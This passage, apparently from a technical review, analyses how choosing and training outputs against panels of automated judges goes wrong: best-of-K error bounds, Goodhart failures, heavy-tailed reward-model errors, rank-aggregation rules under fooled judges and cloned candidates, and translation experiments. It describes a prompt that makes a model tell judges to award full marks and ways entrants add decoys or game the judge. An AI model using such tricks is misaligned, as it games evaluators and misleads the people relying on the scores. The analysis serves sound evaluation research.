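| Four judges, correlation 0.5 | 0.625 | 1.86 | 2.63 | 0.87 | 0.38 |
| Infinitely many judges, correlation 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.67 | 2.35 | 0.72 | 0.32 |
| Four independent judges | 0.25 | 1.18 | 1.67 | 0.39 | 0.19 |

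Going from four correlated judges to infinitely many lowers the first bound only from 1.86 to 1.67, while making the four independent would lower it to 1.18. The bounds depend on $v \times \ln K$, and squaring $K$ doubles $\ln K$, so halving $v$ exactly offsets squaring $K$. An infinite panel choosing among 256 candidates therefore has the same bound, 2.35, as a single judge choosing among 16.

The bounds are loose, especially the one on regret. For the four correlated judges at K = 16, the regret bound is 3.72, about ten times the expected regret in the normal case. Afrin and Shihab simulated 120 combinations of panel size, correlation and K with normal errors, and found that overstatement never exceeded 56% of its bound and regret never exceeded 12% of its bound. Because they drew the errors from the distribution that the theorem assumes, the simulation checks the arithmetic but not whether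 real judges behave this way. They also tested two real reward models, using a third as a proxy for target quality. At K = 32, the largest mean error was 1.02 on average, compared with 2.20 from the formula.

In the normal case, a harder search also finds better answers. Gao and colleagues' work on reward models gives a formula that divides the winner's excess score between quality and error in proportion to their variances. With $v = 0.625$, quality accounts for $1/1.625$, or 62%, of the excess. As K goes from 16 to 256, the winner's expected quality rises from 1.4 to 2.2 and its expected overstatement from 0.9 to 1.4. So a growing overstatement does not by itself mean the answers are getting worse.

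Aouad and colleagues apply the same kind of argument to quality itself. If a reward model has learned from $M$ relevant comparisons and the optimiser may move a KL divergence of $D$ from the starting model, the gain in quality is at most roughly $\sigma\sqrt{2\min(D, \ln M)}$, where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of quality. Once $D$ passes $\ln M$, the comparisons hold too little information to support further gains. Doubling this limit would require $M^4$ comparisons. To test this, they trained small reward models on preferences from a much larger one. A curve of this form explained 97% to 99% of the variation in quality, both for best-of-K and for a method that shifts the output distribution directly. This is some evidence that choosing among normal draws is a fair model of optimising against one reward model, but they did not test panels.

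### Where the bounds do not apply

The theorem covers mean scores, and also weighted means with fixed weights if $v$ bounds the variance of the weighted error. It does not cover Borda count or median rank, because under those rules a candidate's result depends on the other candidates in the batch, so we cannot write it as the candidate's quality plus its own error.

A cruder bound on regret does hold for them, because both satisfy unanimity. If the panel ranks $\hat a$ above the best candidate, at least one judge must have too, and that judge's errors must account for the whole difference in quality. Expected regret is then at most $2\sqrt{2\sigma^2\ln(JK)}$, where $\sigma^2$ is the variance bound for a single judge. For four judges and 16 candidates this gives 5.8, compared with 3.7 for mean scores. The bound also gets looser as the panel grows, because it doesn't account for judges' errors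 cancelling. Rank-based rules may do far better in practice, but proving that would take a different argument.

Another difficulty is that $v$ can be much larger than the variance of the errors measured on a calibration set. Suppose that one answer in a thousand contains a trick that adds 10 points to the panel's score, and that the error is otherwise close to zero. The variance is only 0.1, so using it as $v$ gives a bound of 1.2 for K = 1,000. But a thousand draws have a 63% chance of including the trick, so the expected largest error is 6.3. The smallest $v$ that meets the theorem's condition is about 7.2, which gives a bound of 10. A calibration set of a few hundred answers would probably not contain the trick.

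The theorem also assumes that the candidates come from the distribution on which the scores were calibrated. Afrin and Shihab extend it to searches in which earlier scores guide later proposals, as in prompt tuning, but only if the errors still average zero and stay light-tailed at every step, whatever has happened so far. Training a model on the panel's score can break this condition. If the model moves towards answers that the judges overrate by two points on average, its scores will be two points too high on average even when K = 1, and the bound does not include this error.

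### Four types of Goodhart failure

*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) describes four types of failure in which optimising a measure breaks its link with the goal: regressional, extremal, causal and adversarial. Best-of-K selection on its own can produce regressional and extremal failures. A causal failure requires someone to change how the candidates are made, and an adversarial one requires a second party with different aims.

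The bounds describe regressional failure. The measure equals the goal plus noise, so choosing a high value of the measure also chooses a high value of the noise. Every inexact measure has this problem. *Robustness to fundamental uncertainty in AGI alignment* (2018) connects it with the optimiser's curse, the tendency of the best-looking option to disappoint, and argues that even weak optimisation makes missing the target more likely. By contrast, *Embedded Agency* (2019) considers it the easiest type of failure to deal with, because Bayes' rule supplies a correction. In the normal example, the correction multiplies the panel's scores by 0.62. This makes the winner's score right on average, but because every candidate's score shrinks by the same factor, the panel still picks the same answer and the regret stays the same.

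Extremal failure occurs when high-scoring candidates are unlike those on which the measure was checked. Manheim and Garrabrant describe two ways this can happen. A judge may have learned a rule that is only roughly right, such as "more detail is better", which works for answers of ordinary length but fails for very long ones. Or the relationship between score and quality may change beyond some point, for instance when an answer is so long that a judge reads only the beginning. *Embedded Agency* compares the difference between regressional and extremal failure to that between interpolation and extrapolation, and cautions that the change can be sharp and come without warning. A panel offers protection if its judges fail on different candidates. If they all learned the same rule from similar data, the failure is part of their shared error and does not show up in the calibration set.

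There is evidence that regressional failure is not the whole story. If it were, and the noise were normal, quality would keep rising with the score. Gao and colleagues trained reward models of various sizes to imitate a larger one, which stood in for human judgement, and then optimised against the imitations. The larger model's score first rose and then fell. For best-of-K it followed

$$d\,(\alpha - \beta d),$$

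where $d$ is the square root of the KL divergence and $\alpha$ and $\beta$ depend on the reward model. The curve peaks at $d = \alpha/2\beta$. They chose this form using data up to K = 1,000, and it went on to predict the results at K = 60,000. The $\beta$ term is the part that independent normal noise cannot explain.

Causal failure comes from intervention. Manheim and Garrabrant distinguish three cases, each of which can arise when someone tunes a prompt against a panel:

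- Good answers may tend to have a clear step-by-step layout, which in turn earns marks. If the prompt imposes that layout on every answer, good and bad alike, the layout no longer helps the judges to tell them apart.
- Giving the model more time to reason may raise both quality and score. This is a real gain, but once every answer has it, more of the remaining variation in scores is error. Best-of-K selection then achieves less than it did before.
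- The prompt may lead the model to add a sentence telling the judges to award full marks. This changes the score directly and leaves quality where it was.

Adversarial failure can occur when the people who submit candidates have aims of their own. Suppose a company wants its products mentioned and knows that the panel overrates answers with concrete examples. It can submit answers that use its products as the examples. Mentions of the products may be unrelated to high scores across all answers, yet they will be common among the answers the panel selects. Manheim and Garrabrant call a second version a cobra effect, after a supposed colonial bounty on dead cobras that led people to breed them. In this version, the organiser offers a reward for the measure and participants find an easy way to raise it. The WMT25 entrants who trained on the panel's own judge come close to this.

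Adversaries also make K unknown. If 16 entrants each privately use the same judges to pick the best of 256 outputs, the panel is in effect choosing among 4,096 candidates. The overstatement bound for the four correlated judges is then 3.22, rather than the 1.86 an organiser would calculate from 16 entries.

### Heavy-tailed errors

A distribution has a heavy tail if the chance of exceeding $t$ falls more slowly than any exponential $e^{-\lambda t}$ as $t$ grows. The expected value of $e^{\lambda z}$ is then infinite for every positive $\lambda$, so no $v$ meets the theorem's condition and the bound fails at the third step.

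The largest error also grows much faster with K when the errors have heavier tails. *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) studies errors whose chance of exceeding $t$ falls like $e^{-t^\theta}$. The largest of K such errors grows like $(\ln K)^{1/\theta}$, so squaring K raises it by 41% when the tail resembles that of a normal distribution ($\theta = 2$), doubles it when $\theta = 1$ and quadruples it when $\theta = 1/2$.

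A more serious problem is that the selected answers may be no better than average. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, treat a score as quality plus an independent error and study answers that score above a threshold. If the error is heavy-tailed and quality has a sufficiently lighter tail, raising the threshold eventually brings the average quality of these answers back to the average for all answers. This happens because by far the most likely explanation for an extreme score is then one enormous error, whose size is unrelated to quality. If the error's tail instead falls faster than any exponential and quality has no upper limit, average quality keeps rising with the threshold.

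In *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) distinguish a weak Goodhart's law, where over-optimising a measure is useless for the goal, from a strong one, where it harms the goal. They prove that which law applies depends on the tail of the distribution of the gap between measure and goal. Kwa and colleagues' result is an example of the weak law, since quality returns to its average but does not fall below it.

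Developers often add a penalty on KL divergence to keep a trained model close to its starting point, but heavy tails make this penalty ineffective too. Kwa and colleagues prove that when errors are heavy-tailed, a model can reach any average score with a divergence arbitrarily close to zero. Suppose the chance of an error above $t$ is $t^{-3}$ (for $t$ of at least 1). Errors above 10,000 then occur once in a trillion answers. If a model instead produces them once in 2,000 answers, its average score rises by 7.5, more than eight times the error's original standard deviation of 0.87. Its divergence is only about 0.01, compared with 0.6 for choosing the best of four answers. Zhang and colleagues propose replacing KL with a Rényi divergence, which penalises such rare but large increases in probability more heavily. This reduced score inflation in their experiments.

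A panel gives limited help here. If each judge's error has the same $t^{-3}$ tail, averaging four independent judges makes a very large mean error about 16 times rarer, but the tail of the mean still falls as $t^{-3}$. A harder search will still find such errors, because one judge's error of 40,000 adds 10,000 to the mean. If the judges share the extreme error, averaging doesn't reduce it.

Limiting the scale is more effective. A judge that gives marks from 1 to 5 or from 0 to 100 cannot have a heavy-tailed error, and Kwa and colleagues note that any bounded or light-tailed score prevents this particular catastrophe. Reward models usually have no such limit, so adding a reward model to a panel of prompted judges and averaging the raw scores could introduce the problem. A limit has a drawback when quality itself is heavy-tailed. Their example is a trading program whose capped rewards give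 it no incentive to seek huge gains or avoid huge losses. Limiting the size of an error also does not stop a trained model from making that error in every answer.

### Do real judges have heavy tails?

Kwa and colleagues looked for heavy tails in the scores of two open reward models, a 1.4-billion-parameter model and the 7-billion-parameter Starling. They scored 30,000 strings of random tokens with each model, and used Starling to score 16,000 texts written by a Llama model. Most of the distributions looked close to normal. Starling's scores for the random strings were ambiguous, but those strings are nothing like what a language model would write.

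They also searched for token sequences that Starling overrates. The best one scored 2.24, against an average of 0.33 for ordinary text, but it was so improbable that a model using it 1% of the time would have a divergence of about 13. That is more than best-of-K selection reaches with 60,000 samples, and it would raise the average score by less than 0.03. The search covered a tiny part of the possible sequences, so it does not rule out worse ones. Both models are also old and small by present standards, and Kwa and colleagues measured the tail of the scores and inferred from it that the errors are light-tailed too.

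Even when the tails are heavy, the KL theorem shows only that disastrous models exist close to the starting point. Whether training finds them depends on its dynamics. Kwa and colleagues think the KL divergence would more likely grow as well, which could let quality improve.

Light-tailed errors do not guarantee that selecting for high scores improves quality. The favourable results of Kwa and colleagues assume that error and quality are independent, which they doubt holds in practice. They suspect that dependence explains why Gao and colleagues saw quality fall although reward models appear to be light-tailed. In one of their examples, quality is normal with variance 1. The judge scores answers exactly right when their quality is more than one standard deviation from the average, and makes a normal error with variance 4 on the rest. Its errors are light-tailed and unbiased at every level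 of quality. Yet a score above 5 is more than ten thousand times as likely to come from a middling answer as from an excellent one, so choosing extreme scores yields average quality.

*Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* (2026) finds the same effect when answers are simply right or wrong. Let the scores of right answers be normal with mean $\mu_c$ and standard deviation $\sigma_c$, and those of wrong answers normal with $\mu_w$ and $\sigma_w$. If right answers score higher on average but wrong ones vary more, best-of-K selection helps at first and then does harm. The best wrong answer catches up with the best right one at roughly

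$$K^* = \exp\left(\frac{(\mu_c - \mu_w)^2}{2(\sigma_w - \sigma_c)^2}\right).$$

With a one-point advantage for right answers and standard deviations of 1 and 1.4, that is about 23 candidates. If the second standard deviation is 1.2, it is about 270,000. The formula is a first approximation, but it shows that a small difference in spread can decide whether a search budget is safe. Afrin and Shihab's bounds still hold, because they do not require error to be independent of quality. They limit the regret but do not guarantee that a larger K will improve the answer.

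To detect this difference in spread, someone has to label enough high-scoring candidates to see whether quality is still rising near the top, because a panel's average accuracy on a calibration set does not show it. *Whether or Where?* (2026) makes this check by comparing candidates' score ranks with their true quality inside a fixed pool. It also tests a rule that uses held-out labels to decide how many candidates to draw.

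## Which rules withstand fooled judges and added candidates?

Selecting for high scores tends to turn up answers that some judges overrate, and the aggregation rule determines how many of those judges it takes to change the winner. Median rank, Copeland and Kemeny protect a panel well when only a minority of judges is wrong. The Borda count sometimes picks the right winner even when the majority is wrong, but anyone who can add candidates to the batch can change the Borda result, even if every judge still ranks the original candidates in the same order.

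### How far a judge can move a candidate

A judge can place a candidate anywhere from first to last, so with $n$ candidates and $J$ judges, one judge can move a candidate's mean rank by at most $(n-1)/J$ places. With 128 candidates and five judges, that is 25.4 places. Two fooled judges out of five cannot push the median rank outside the range of ranks that the other three gave. If those three ranked a candidate 3rd, 5th and 9th, its median rank stays between 3 and 9 whatever ranks the other two give.

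The two rules differ most when one judge wrongly ranks a good answer last. This can happen when a program cannot read a judge's output and records a mark of zero. If the other four judges rank the answer first, its median rank is still 1, but its mean rank is 26.4. Under the worst-rank rule, it drops to the bottom of the list.

Selecting for high scores mostly produces the opposite error, in which a judge ranks a bad answer first. The median gives less protection against this error. Suppose five judges would normally rank a bad answer 8th, 40th, 60th, 90th and 110th out of 128. A trick in the text then makes some of them rank it first, starting with those that would have ranked it lowest.

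| Fooled judges | Mean rank | Median rank | Worst rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 61.6 | 60 | 110 |
| 1 | 39.8 | 40 | 90 |
| 2 | 22.0 | 8 | 60 |
| 3 | 10.2 | 1 | 40 |
| 4 | 2.4 | 1 | 8 |

If all five judges would normally rank a good answer tenth, and each fooled judge moves it down to eleventh, the bad answer overtakes it with two fooled judges under median rank, three under Borda and four under worst rank. Two fooled judges also give the bad answer a majority over the good one, which is what Copeland and Kemeny count, because the judge that ranked the bad answer 8th already preferred it. With two fooled judges, the other three ranks run from 8 to 60 and the median is the best of them, so median rank protects less well when the judges that have not been fooled disagree.

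In the earlier five-judge example, three judges ranked the answers A, B, C, D and two ranked them B, C, D, A. Median rank, Copeland and Kemeny picked A, so they fail if the three judges who ranked A first were fooled. Borda and worst rank picked B, so they fail if the two judges who ranked A last are wrong.

How often judges err together determines which case is more likely. If a trick fools each of five judges 10% of the time, independently of the others, it fools three or more of them less than 1% of the time. But Kohli's nine judges were all wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, so panel builders cannot assume that wrong majorities are rare.

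### Breakdown functions

Goibert and colleagues measure robustness with a breakdown function, which gives the smallest share of the rankings that has to change in order to alter the combined ranking by a given amount. If $p$ is the original distribution of rankings, $T(p)$ the combined ranking and $d$ the distance between two rankings, the function is

$$\varepsilon^{*}(\delta) = \inf\Big\{\varepsilon > 0 : \sup_{q:\, \mathrm{TV}(p,q) \le \varepsilon} d\big(T(p), T(q)\big) \ge \delta\Big\}.$$

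Here $q$ is an altered distribution, and the total variation distance $\mathrm{TV}(p,q)$ is the share of rankings that differ between $p$ and $q$. The value of $d$ is the share of pairs in opposite order, so $\delta = 1$ means a complete reversal.

A four-item comparison of Kemeny, Borda and the rule that minimises absolute rank differences concludes that no rule is more robust than the others at every $\delta$. The comparison is incomplete because it gives only lower bounds for Borda and the rank-difference rule. The result for Kemeny is clearer, since changing less than 5% of the rankings can reverse more than half of the pairs.

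How fragile Kemeny is depends on how much the rankings agree. When they are spread almost evenly over all possible orders, a tiny change to them can reverse the result. When nearly all are identical, only a large change has any effect. When almost all follow one of two orders that differ only in a pair of neighbours, a small change is enough to decide which neighbour comes first, but altering the result any further takes a large one. Goibert and colleagues see the same mechanism behind fake reviews, which can easily lift a product above its close competitors.

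A panel of five cannot change by 5%, since each judge makes up 20% of it. A more direct measure for a small panel is the margin of victory, the smallest number of votes that must change to give a different winner. In the five-judge example, this margin is 1 under all five rules. For instance, Borda's winner changes from B to A if one of the two dissenters switches to the ranking A, B, C, D, and Kemeny's changes from A to B if one of the other three judges swaps A and B.

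*Decentralized Ranking Aggregation via Gossip* (Le Caillec, van Elst and colleagues, 2026) compared Borda and Copeland in a simulation where 3,000 voters on a network repeatedly averaged their information with their neighbours'. Most voters' rankings of seven items were scattered around a true order, but between 1% and 45% of voters held the exact reverse of that order. Early on, Copeland broke down with fewer reversed voters than Borda did, but it made smaller errors once information had spread. The experiment therefore gives no clear reason to prefer either rule. Its reversed voters also differ from a fooled judge, which may misjudge only one answer.

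They also prove a lower bound on the share of voters an attacker must corrupt to change the ranking. For Borda in the five-judge example, the bound is 2.6%, which is no help because the smallest share an attacker can corrupt is one judge, or 20%.

### Ties as a remedy

Goibert and colleagues' remedy is to allow ties. Their method, Downward Merge, starts from a ranking such as Kemeny's and merges neighbouring candidates into a tie if every pair in the tie is within a chosen threshold of an even split. A group can fail this test even when each candidate is nearly even with the next. In one of their examples, 52% of rankings put B above C and 51% put C above D, but 70% put B above D. With a small threshold, either B and C or C and D can tie, but not all three.

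In tests with four items, Downward Merge was much more robust than Kemeny when the data contained near-ties, and it fitted the rankings almost as well. It also did well on randomly generated Plackett–Luce data. If the threshold is wide enough to tie everything, no attacker can change the result, but the result contains no information.

A small panel needs a wider threshold than the 5 percentage points that worked well in one of these tests. The closest split among five judges is 3 to 2, or 60%, which is 10 points from even, so a 5-point threshold would never produce a tie. With a 10-point threshold, the five-judge example gives a tie between A and B, followed by C and then D. B, C and D cannot tie because all five judges agree on their order. Someone who needs a single winner still has to choose between A and B, but only needs to check those two answers by other means.

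### The geometric median

Many panels mark each answer on several criteria at once. Acharya, Pan and Verkhovsky (2026), in *ROPOLL*, combine such marks with the geometric median instead of the mean. If $y_i$ is the list of marks from judge $i$, treated as a point in space, the geometric median is the point with the smallest total distance to all the judges:

$$\hat y = \arg\min_{z} \sum_{i=1}^{N} \lVert z - y_i \rVert.$$

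With a single criterion, the geometric median is the ordinary median. With several, a program starts from the mean, weights each judge by one divided by its distance from the current estimate, and takes the weighted mean as the new estimate. It repeats this until the estimate settles. At each step, a judge far from the others gets less weight than they do.

If two of three judges give marks within a distance $r$ of the correct marks, the geometric median is within $1.15r$ of the correct marks, however wrong the third judge is. The mean's error has no such limit when marks can take any value. But two bad judges out of three can move the geometric median anywhere.

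The paper's guarantee for judges with correlated errors is much weaker. It holds with probability at least $1 - 1/(\beta^2 N_{\text{eff}})$, where $\beta$ is less than one half and $N_{\text{eff}}$ is the effective number of judges. This bound is positive only if $N_{\text{eff}}$ is above four. Acharya and colleagues estimate that it is about 1.5 for three judges on two of their datasets, so the guarantee is vacuous for those panels, although they call it non-trivial.

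The experiments by Acharya and colleagues are more informative. The team had thirteen open models, with 4 to 675 billion parameters, mark answers from three datasets, and formed four committees of three from these models. They then replaced between 0% and 50% of the judges' verdicts with bad ones and compared the combined marks with reference labels.

| Replacement | What the bad marks look like | Error of the geometric median compared with the mean |
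|---|---|---|
| None | – | up to 6.4% higher, typically 0.9% |
| Zeros | 0 on every criterion | within 0.3 |
| Inverted | top mark minus the correct mark | within 0.3 |
| Random extremes | lowest or highest mark, at random for each criterion | lower, for example 1.18 against 1.45 |
| Heavy-tailed | correct mark plus 10 plus an unlimited random number | 10 to 1,000 times lower |

The gain against random extremes, measured with 30% of verdicts replaced, is the most relevant to real panels. Taking an ordinary median for each criterion did worse in this test than the geometric median, because each bad mark looks plausible alone and only the combination is odd. Acharya and colleagues treat differences of up to 0.3 for zeros and inverted marks as negligible, but the gain from 1.45 to 1.18 is no larger.

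The geometric median's enormous gains over the mean against heavy-tailed errors are less useful than they look. In the largest, with 40% of verdicts replaced, the error was 4,951 for the mean and 9.2 for the geometric median. The correct marks in that dataset run from 0 to 4, so neither result is usable. Rejecting marks outside the scale would remove most of this corruption, and the ordinary median performed about as well as the geometric median against it.

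Some of the corruption also occurs in practice. Programs failed to read 0.59% of judges' outputs on one dataset and 3.38% on another, and recorded each failure as zero. On the second dataset, the failure rate for the smallest judge was 33%. A developer can avoid that error more simply by treating the mark as missing. When Acharya and colleagues replaced marks with correct ones plus a little unbiased noise, the mean did slightly better than either median, as theory predicts.

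The experiment corrupted each judge independently, but even then, at a rate of 30%, at least two of three judges are corrupted on 22% of answers. A trick that works on several judges at once would produce bad majorities more often, but the experiment did not test such tricks.

### Majority rules and search spam

An early version of this problem arose in web search when page owners began to tailor pages to search engines' ranking formulas. Dwork, Kumar and colleagues (2001), in *Rank aggregation methods for the Web*, wanted to combine several engines' results so that pages that had fooled some of the engines would rank low. They define spam as a page that an engine ranks higher than a typical user thinks it should, so owners can still raise a page's rank by improving its content.

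Their defence relies on an extension of Condorcet's condition. If the pages fall into two groups, and a majority of engines prefers every page in the first group to every page in the second, the whole first group must come out on top. Kemeny satisfies this condition and Borda does not. Because Kemeny is slow to compute, they propose a cheaper procedure called local Kemenization, which repairs any combined ranking:

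1. Start with a combined ranking, such as Borda's, and take its candidates one at a time from the top.
2. Add each candidate at the bottom of a new list.
3. Move it up one place at a time for as long as a majority prefers it to the candidate directly above.

In the five-judge example, Borda's order is B, A, C, D. The repair moves A above B because three of the five judges prefer A to B, which gives the Kemeny order A, B, C, D. The repaired ranking satisfies the extended condition and differs from Borda's order only where a majority supports the change.

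The method works only if most engines are right about each pair of pages. Dwork and colleagues assume that, for any two pages, the majority of engines agrees with the majority of human raters. They argue that if a page has fooled most of the engines, no combination of them can defeat it. This is slightly too pessimistic. In the example, Borda rejects A even when three of the five judges have been fooled, though only because the other two rank A well below B. Applying local Kemenization would then make this correct result wrong.

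Dwork and colleagues call their evidence on spam anecdotal. They used seven engines and three queries, and picked nine pages that they considered overrated by at least two engines. One page that an engine had ranked first came 77th under one of their two preferred methods and 93rd under the other. These methods may have worked partly because the engines' results overlapped little. In a separate test with 38 queries, about two thirds of the pages in the combined results came from only one engine's top 100, so an overrated page often had support from few engines. Judges on a panel all see the same answers, and their errors overlap far too much for this defence to work.

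### How added candidates change a Borda result

An optimiser also controls which answers the judges compare. Suppose the five judges see only A and B, and Borda picks A by 3 points to 2. Now add C, which every judge ranks just below B without changing the order of A and B. Three judges rank the answers A, B, C and two rank them B, C, A, so B wins by 7 points to 6.

Each added candidate X raises B's lead over A by one for every judge that ranks them B, X, A and lowers it by one for every judge that ranks them A, X, B. X is an effective decoy for B if the judges that prefer B put X between the two, while the judges that prefer A put it below both.

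A slightly worse copy of B does exactly this. If $a$ judges prefer A, $b$ judges prefer B, and someone adds $Q$ copies that every judge ranks just below B, B's lead becomes

$$b(1+Q) - a.$$

B therefore wins when $Q$ exceeds $a/b - 1$. If only one judge in five prefers B, four copies are enough for B to win by 21 points to 20. *Obvious Independence of Clones* (2022) proves more generally that adding enough copies of a candidate can overturn any Borda defeat by one opponent, if at least one voter prefers the candidate to that opponent.

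Decoys remove much of Borda's resistance to fooled judges. When the set of candidates is fixed, one fooled judge out of five can do little for an answer that the others rank low, but with four copies in the batch, the same judge can make that answer beat A, which the other four prefer. Median rank, Copeland and Kemeny still pick A in that case, because four of the five judges rank it first.

A batch can contain copies without anyone planning it, because a model often writes many versions of the same answer. Suppose that a trick appears in a share $s$ of a batch. It leads $f$ of the $J$ judges to rank all the answers that use it at the top, and the other judges rank these answers at the bottom. If the judges otherwise agree on the order, an answer with the trick wins under Borda once

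$$s > 1 - \frac{f}{J}.$$

With two fooled judges out of five, the trick wins when more than 60% of the batch uses it. Training that makes the trick more common therefore also makes it more likely to win. A rule that follows majorities never picks it while fewer than half the judges are fooled.

### Independence of clones

Nicolaus Tideman introduced the standard condition for this problem, independence of clones, in 1987. Two candidates are clones if every voter ranks them next to each other. A rule is independent of clones if removing one clone leaves every other candidate's result unchanged, and if the remaining clone wins exactly when one of the pair would have won. This is weaker than Arrow's independence condition, which covers every added candidate, so some reasonable rules can satisfy it.

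None of the five rules compared so far withstands fooled judges and added candidates. The three judges from the earlier cycle rank the answers ABC, BCA and CAB, so A, B and C tie under every rule. Suppose a fourth answer, B′, is added, and every judge ranks it just below B.

| Rule | Winner after adding B′ |
|---|---|
| Borda | B |
| Median rank | A and B tie |
| Worst rank | B |
| Copeland | A and B tie |
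| Kemeny | A |

C loses its share of first place every time. Under Kemeny, adding the copy B′ even hurts B, because A beats both B and B′ by a majority, so ranking A above them now avoids more disagreements.

Adding clones is nevertheless much less able to change the winner under Copeland and Kemeny than under Borda. If A beats every rival by a majority, it also beats every clone of those rivals by the same majority, so both rules still put A first. Clones of other candidates can change the winner under these two rules only when no candidate beats all the others.

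*Cloning in Elections* (2014) reports that Tideman found only one well-known rule that met his condition. For a single winner, this rule is instant-runoff voting, which repeatedly eliminates the candidate with the fewest first places. It suits a panel of judges badly because it immediately eliminates every answer that no judge ranks first. With five judges and 128 answers, that removes at least 123 answers, including any that all five judges rank second. A fooled judge that ranks a bad answer first also guarantees that the answer survives this first elimination.

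Two other rules satisfy the condition, and both always pick a candidate that beats every rival by a majority:

- Ranked Pairs, Tideman's own proposal, takes the majority verdicts in order of size and accepts each one unless it would complete a cycle with those already accepted.
- Schulze's rule also compares candidates through chains of majority verdicts, and rates each chain by its narrowest majority. The winner is a candidate whose strongest chain to each rival is at least as strong as the rival's strongest chain back.

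*Split Cycle* (2020) explains that the original version of Ranked Pairs is independent of clones only when no two majorities are the same size, except those that differ only by swapping one clone for another. With five judges, the winning side can lead only by one, three or five votes, so at least two of the six majorities among any four distinct answers must be equal. Zavist and Tideman solved this in 1989 by letting one designated voter break ties, which means that voters no longer count equally. *Split Cycle* describes a way to restore equality, in which a candidate wins if it would win with at least one of the voters as the tie-breaker, but this can still leave several winners tied.

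All of these rules pick A in the five-judge example, so independence of clones gives no protection when A has fooled the majority.

### Near-copies

Two versions of an answer are rarely perfect clones, because some judge will usually rank another answer between them. In *Independence of Approximate Clones*, Delemazure (2026) uses two measures of how close a pair of candidates is to being perfect clones. The first, $\alpha$, is the share of voters that do not rank the two next to each other, and the second, $\beta$, is the average number of candidates that voters place between them. If one judge out of five puts ten answers between two versions and the rest put none, $\alpha$ is 0.2 and $\beta$ is 2. For comparison, averaged over all pairs of 128 candidates, $\alpha$ is 0.98 and $\beta$ is 42, whatever the rankings are.

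With four or more candidates, the guarantee fails if the clones are imperfect. Delemazure proves that for any $\alpha$ or $\beta$ above zero, removing one of the two clones can change the result under instant-runoff voting, Ranked Pairs and Schulze's rule. With three candidates, a weaker form of the guarantee holds for some values of $\alpha$.

These are worst cases, and the results on real rankings are better. Delemazure examined Scottish local elections, votes in small deliberating juries and the rankings of figure-skating judges. The closer two candidates were to being clones, the less often removing one changed the winner, especially under the rules that are independent of perfect clones. The skating data are the closest to a panel of automated judges, but the study included neither automated judges nor candidates added to influence the result.

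A developer can also avoid the problem by having each judge mark every answer separately and averaging the marks instead of combining ranks. This fails if the developer rescales each judge's marks using the batch, as the WMT25 organisers did with medians and percentiles, because added candidates then change the scale. The developer can instead use a fixed set of reference answers and have each judge give a candidate one point for every reference answer it beats, so that its points do not depend on the rest of the batch. However, candidates that beat every reference answer all get the same points, and strong optimisation may produce many of them.

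### Why misreporting is a separate problem

A different weakness of voting rules is that a voter can sometimes get a winner it prefers by reporting a false ranking. The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem shows that every rule that picks a single winner from voters' rankings has this weakness if at least three candidates can win and no one voter always decides the result.

Automated judges have no reason to misreport, so the theorem matters for a panel only if someone with a stake in the result controls a judge and can adjust its output to suit the rule. Goibert and colleagues note that researchers have since found a useful false ranking usually easy to calculate in practice, although computer scientists once hoped the calculation would be hard enough to deter manipulation.

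## What happened when outputs were optimised against panels?

The clearest evidence comes from machine translation, where people rated the results. In a controlled experiment, translations with the best mean rank across several metrics beat ordinary translations, while translations picked by a single metric generally did not. In the WMT25 contest, however, the system that the panel ranked highest did considerably worse with human raters. Experiments on reward models mostly used a larger model instead of human raters, and found that combining several reward models reduces over-optimisation.

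### Choosing among 128 translations

In *Mitigating Metric Bias in Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding*, Kovacs, Deutsch and Freitag (2024) had a model produce 128 translations of each segment and used automatic metrics to choose one. By the best-of-K formula given earlier, choosing among 128 gives a KL divergence of about 3.9, compared with 0.6 for choosing among four.

If a metric needs no reference, the program simply keeps the translation with the highest score. Many metrics do need one, and nobody has a human translation of a text that is being translated for the first time. Minimum Bayes risk (MBR) decoding solves this by using the model's own samples as stand-in references. If $m(a,b)$ is the metric's score for translation $a$ when $b$ serves as the reference, the program picks the translation with the highest average:

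$$u(a) = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{b} m(a,b).$$

The winner is the translation that the metric rates as most similar to the others. If nearly all the samples translate "bank" as a place that lends money, a sample that translates it as a riverside will score badly. Comparing every sample with every other takes about 16,000 comparisons per segment for each metric when there are 128 samples. Each translation's score also depends on the rest of the batch, so if the model makes the same mistake in most of its samples, those samples raise one another's scores.

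Kovacs and colleagues ranked the 128 translations separately under each metric, then combined the rankings using one of four rules: mean rank (the Borda order), median rank, worst rank or 75th-percentile rank. A translation's 75th-percentile rank is the rank it equals or beats under three quarters of the metrics, so it lies between the median and the worst rank. In the earlier example of a bad answer that five judges would normally rank 8th, 40th, 60th, 90th and 110th, three judges must be fooled for this rule to put the bad answer ahead of the good one, the same number as under mean rank.

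Experts then rated 400 segments in each of six language pairs. Choosing by mean rank generally produced better translations than ordinary decoding, in which the model writes one translation directly, but choosing by a single metric did not.

A sample of this size can detect fairly small differences. If the difference between two methods' ratings has a standard deviation of $s$ across segments, an average difference of about $0.1s$ is statistically significant within one language pair, and about $0.04s$ across all six. A small benefit from single-metric selection could still have gone undetected in some pairs. Ordinary decoding is also harder to beat than a random sample, because sampling tends to produce somewhat worse translations, and selection has to make up that loss before it can show a gain.

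### Why other metrics gave the wrong answer

Researchers usually try to avoid circular results by selecting with one metric and evaluating with another. Kovacs and colleagues found that this was not enough, a problem they call metric bias. Other neural metrics, which are learned models like the one used for selection, also scored the selected translations higher than ordinary ones, although the experts found no general improvement.

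The normal model from the discussion of best-of-K selection shows how this can happen. Let quality vary among the candidates with variance $\tau^2$, let each metric's error have variance $\sigma^2$, and let the errors of the selecting metric and the held-out metric have correlation $r$. A candidate that the first metric overrates is then, on average, one that the second overrates too, and

$$\frac{\text{gain on the held-out metric}}{\text{true gain}} = 1 + \frac{r\sigma^2}{\tau^2}.$$

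If quality and error have equal variance and $r$ is 0.5, the held-out metric shows a gain 1.5 times the true one. But 128 translations of one sentence by one model are often similar in quality. If the variance of quality is a fifth of the variance of error, with the same $r$, the held-out metric shows a gain 3.5 times the true one. A small or undetectable improvement can therefore look large on every neural metric in use.

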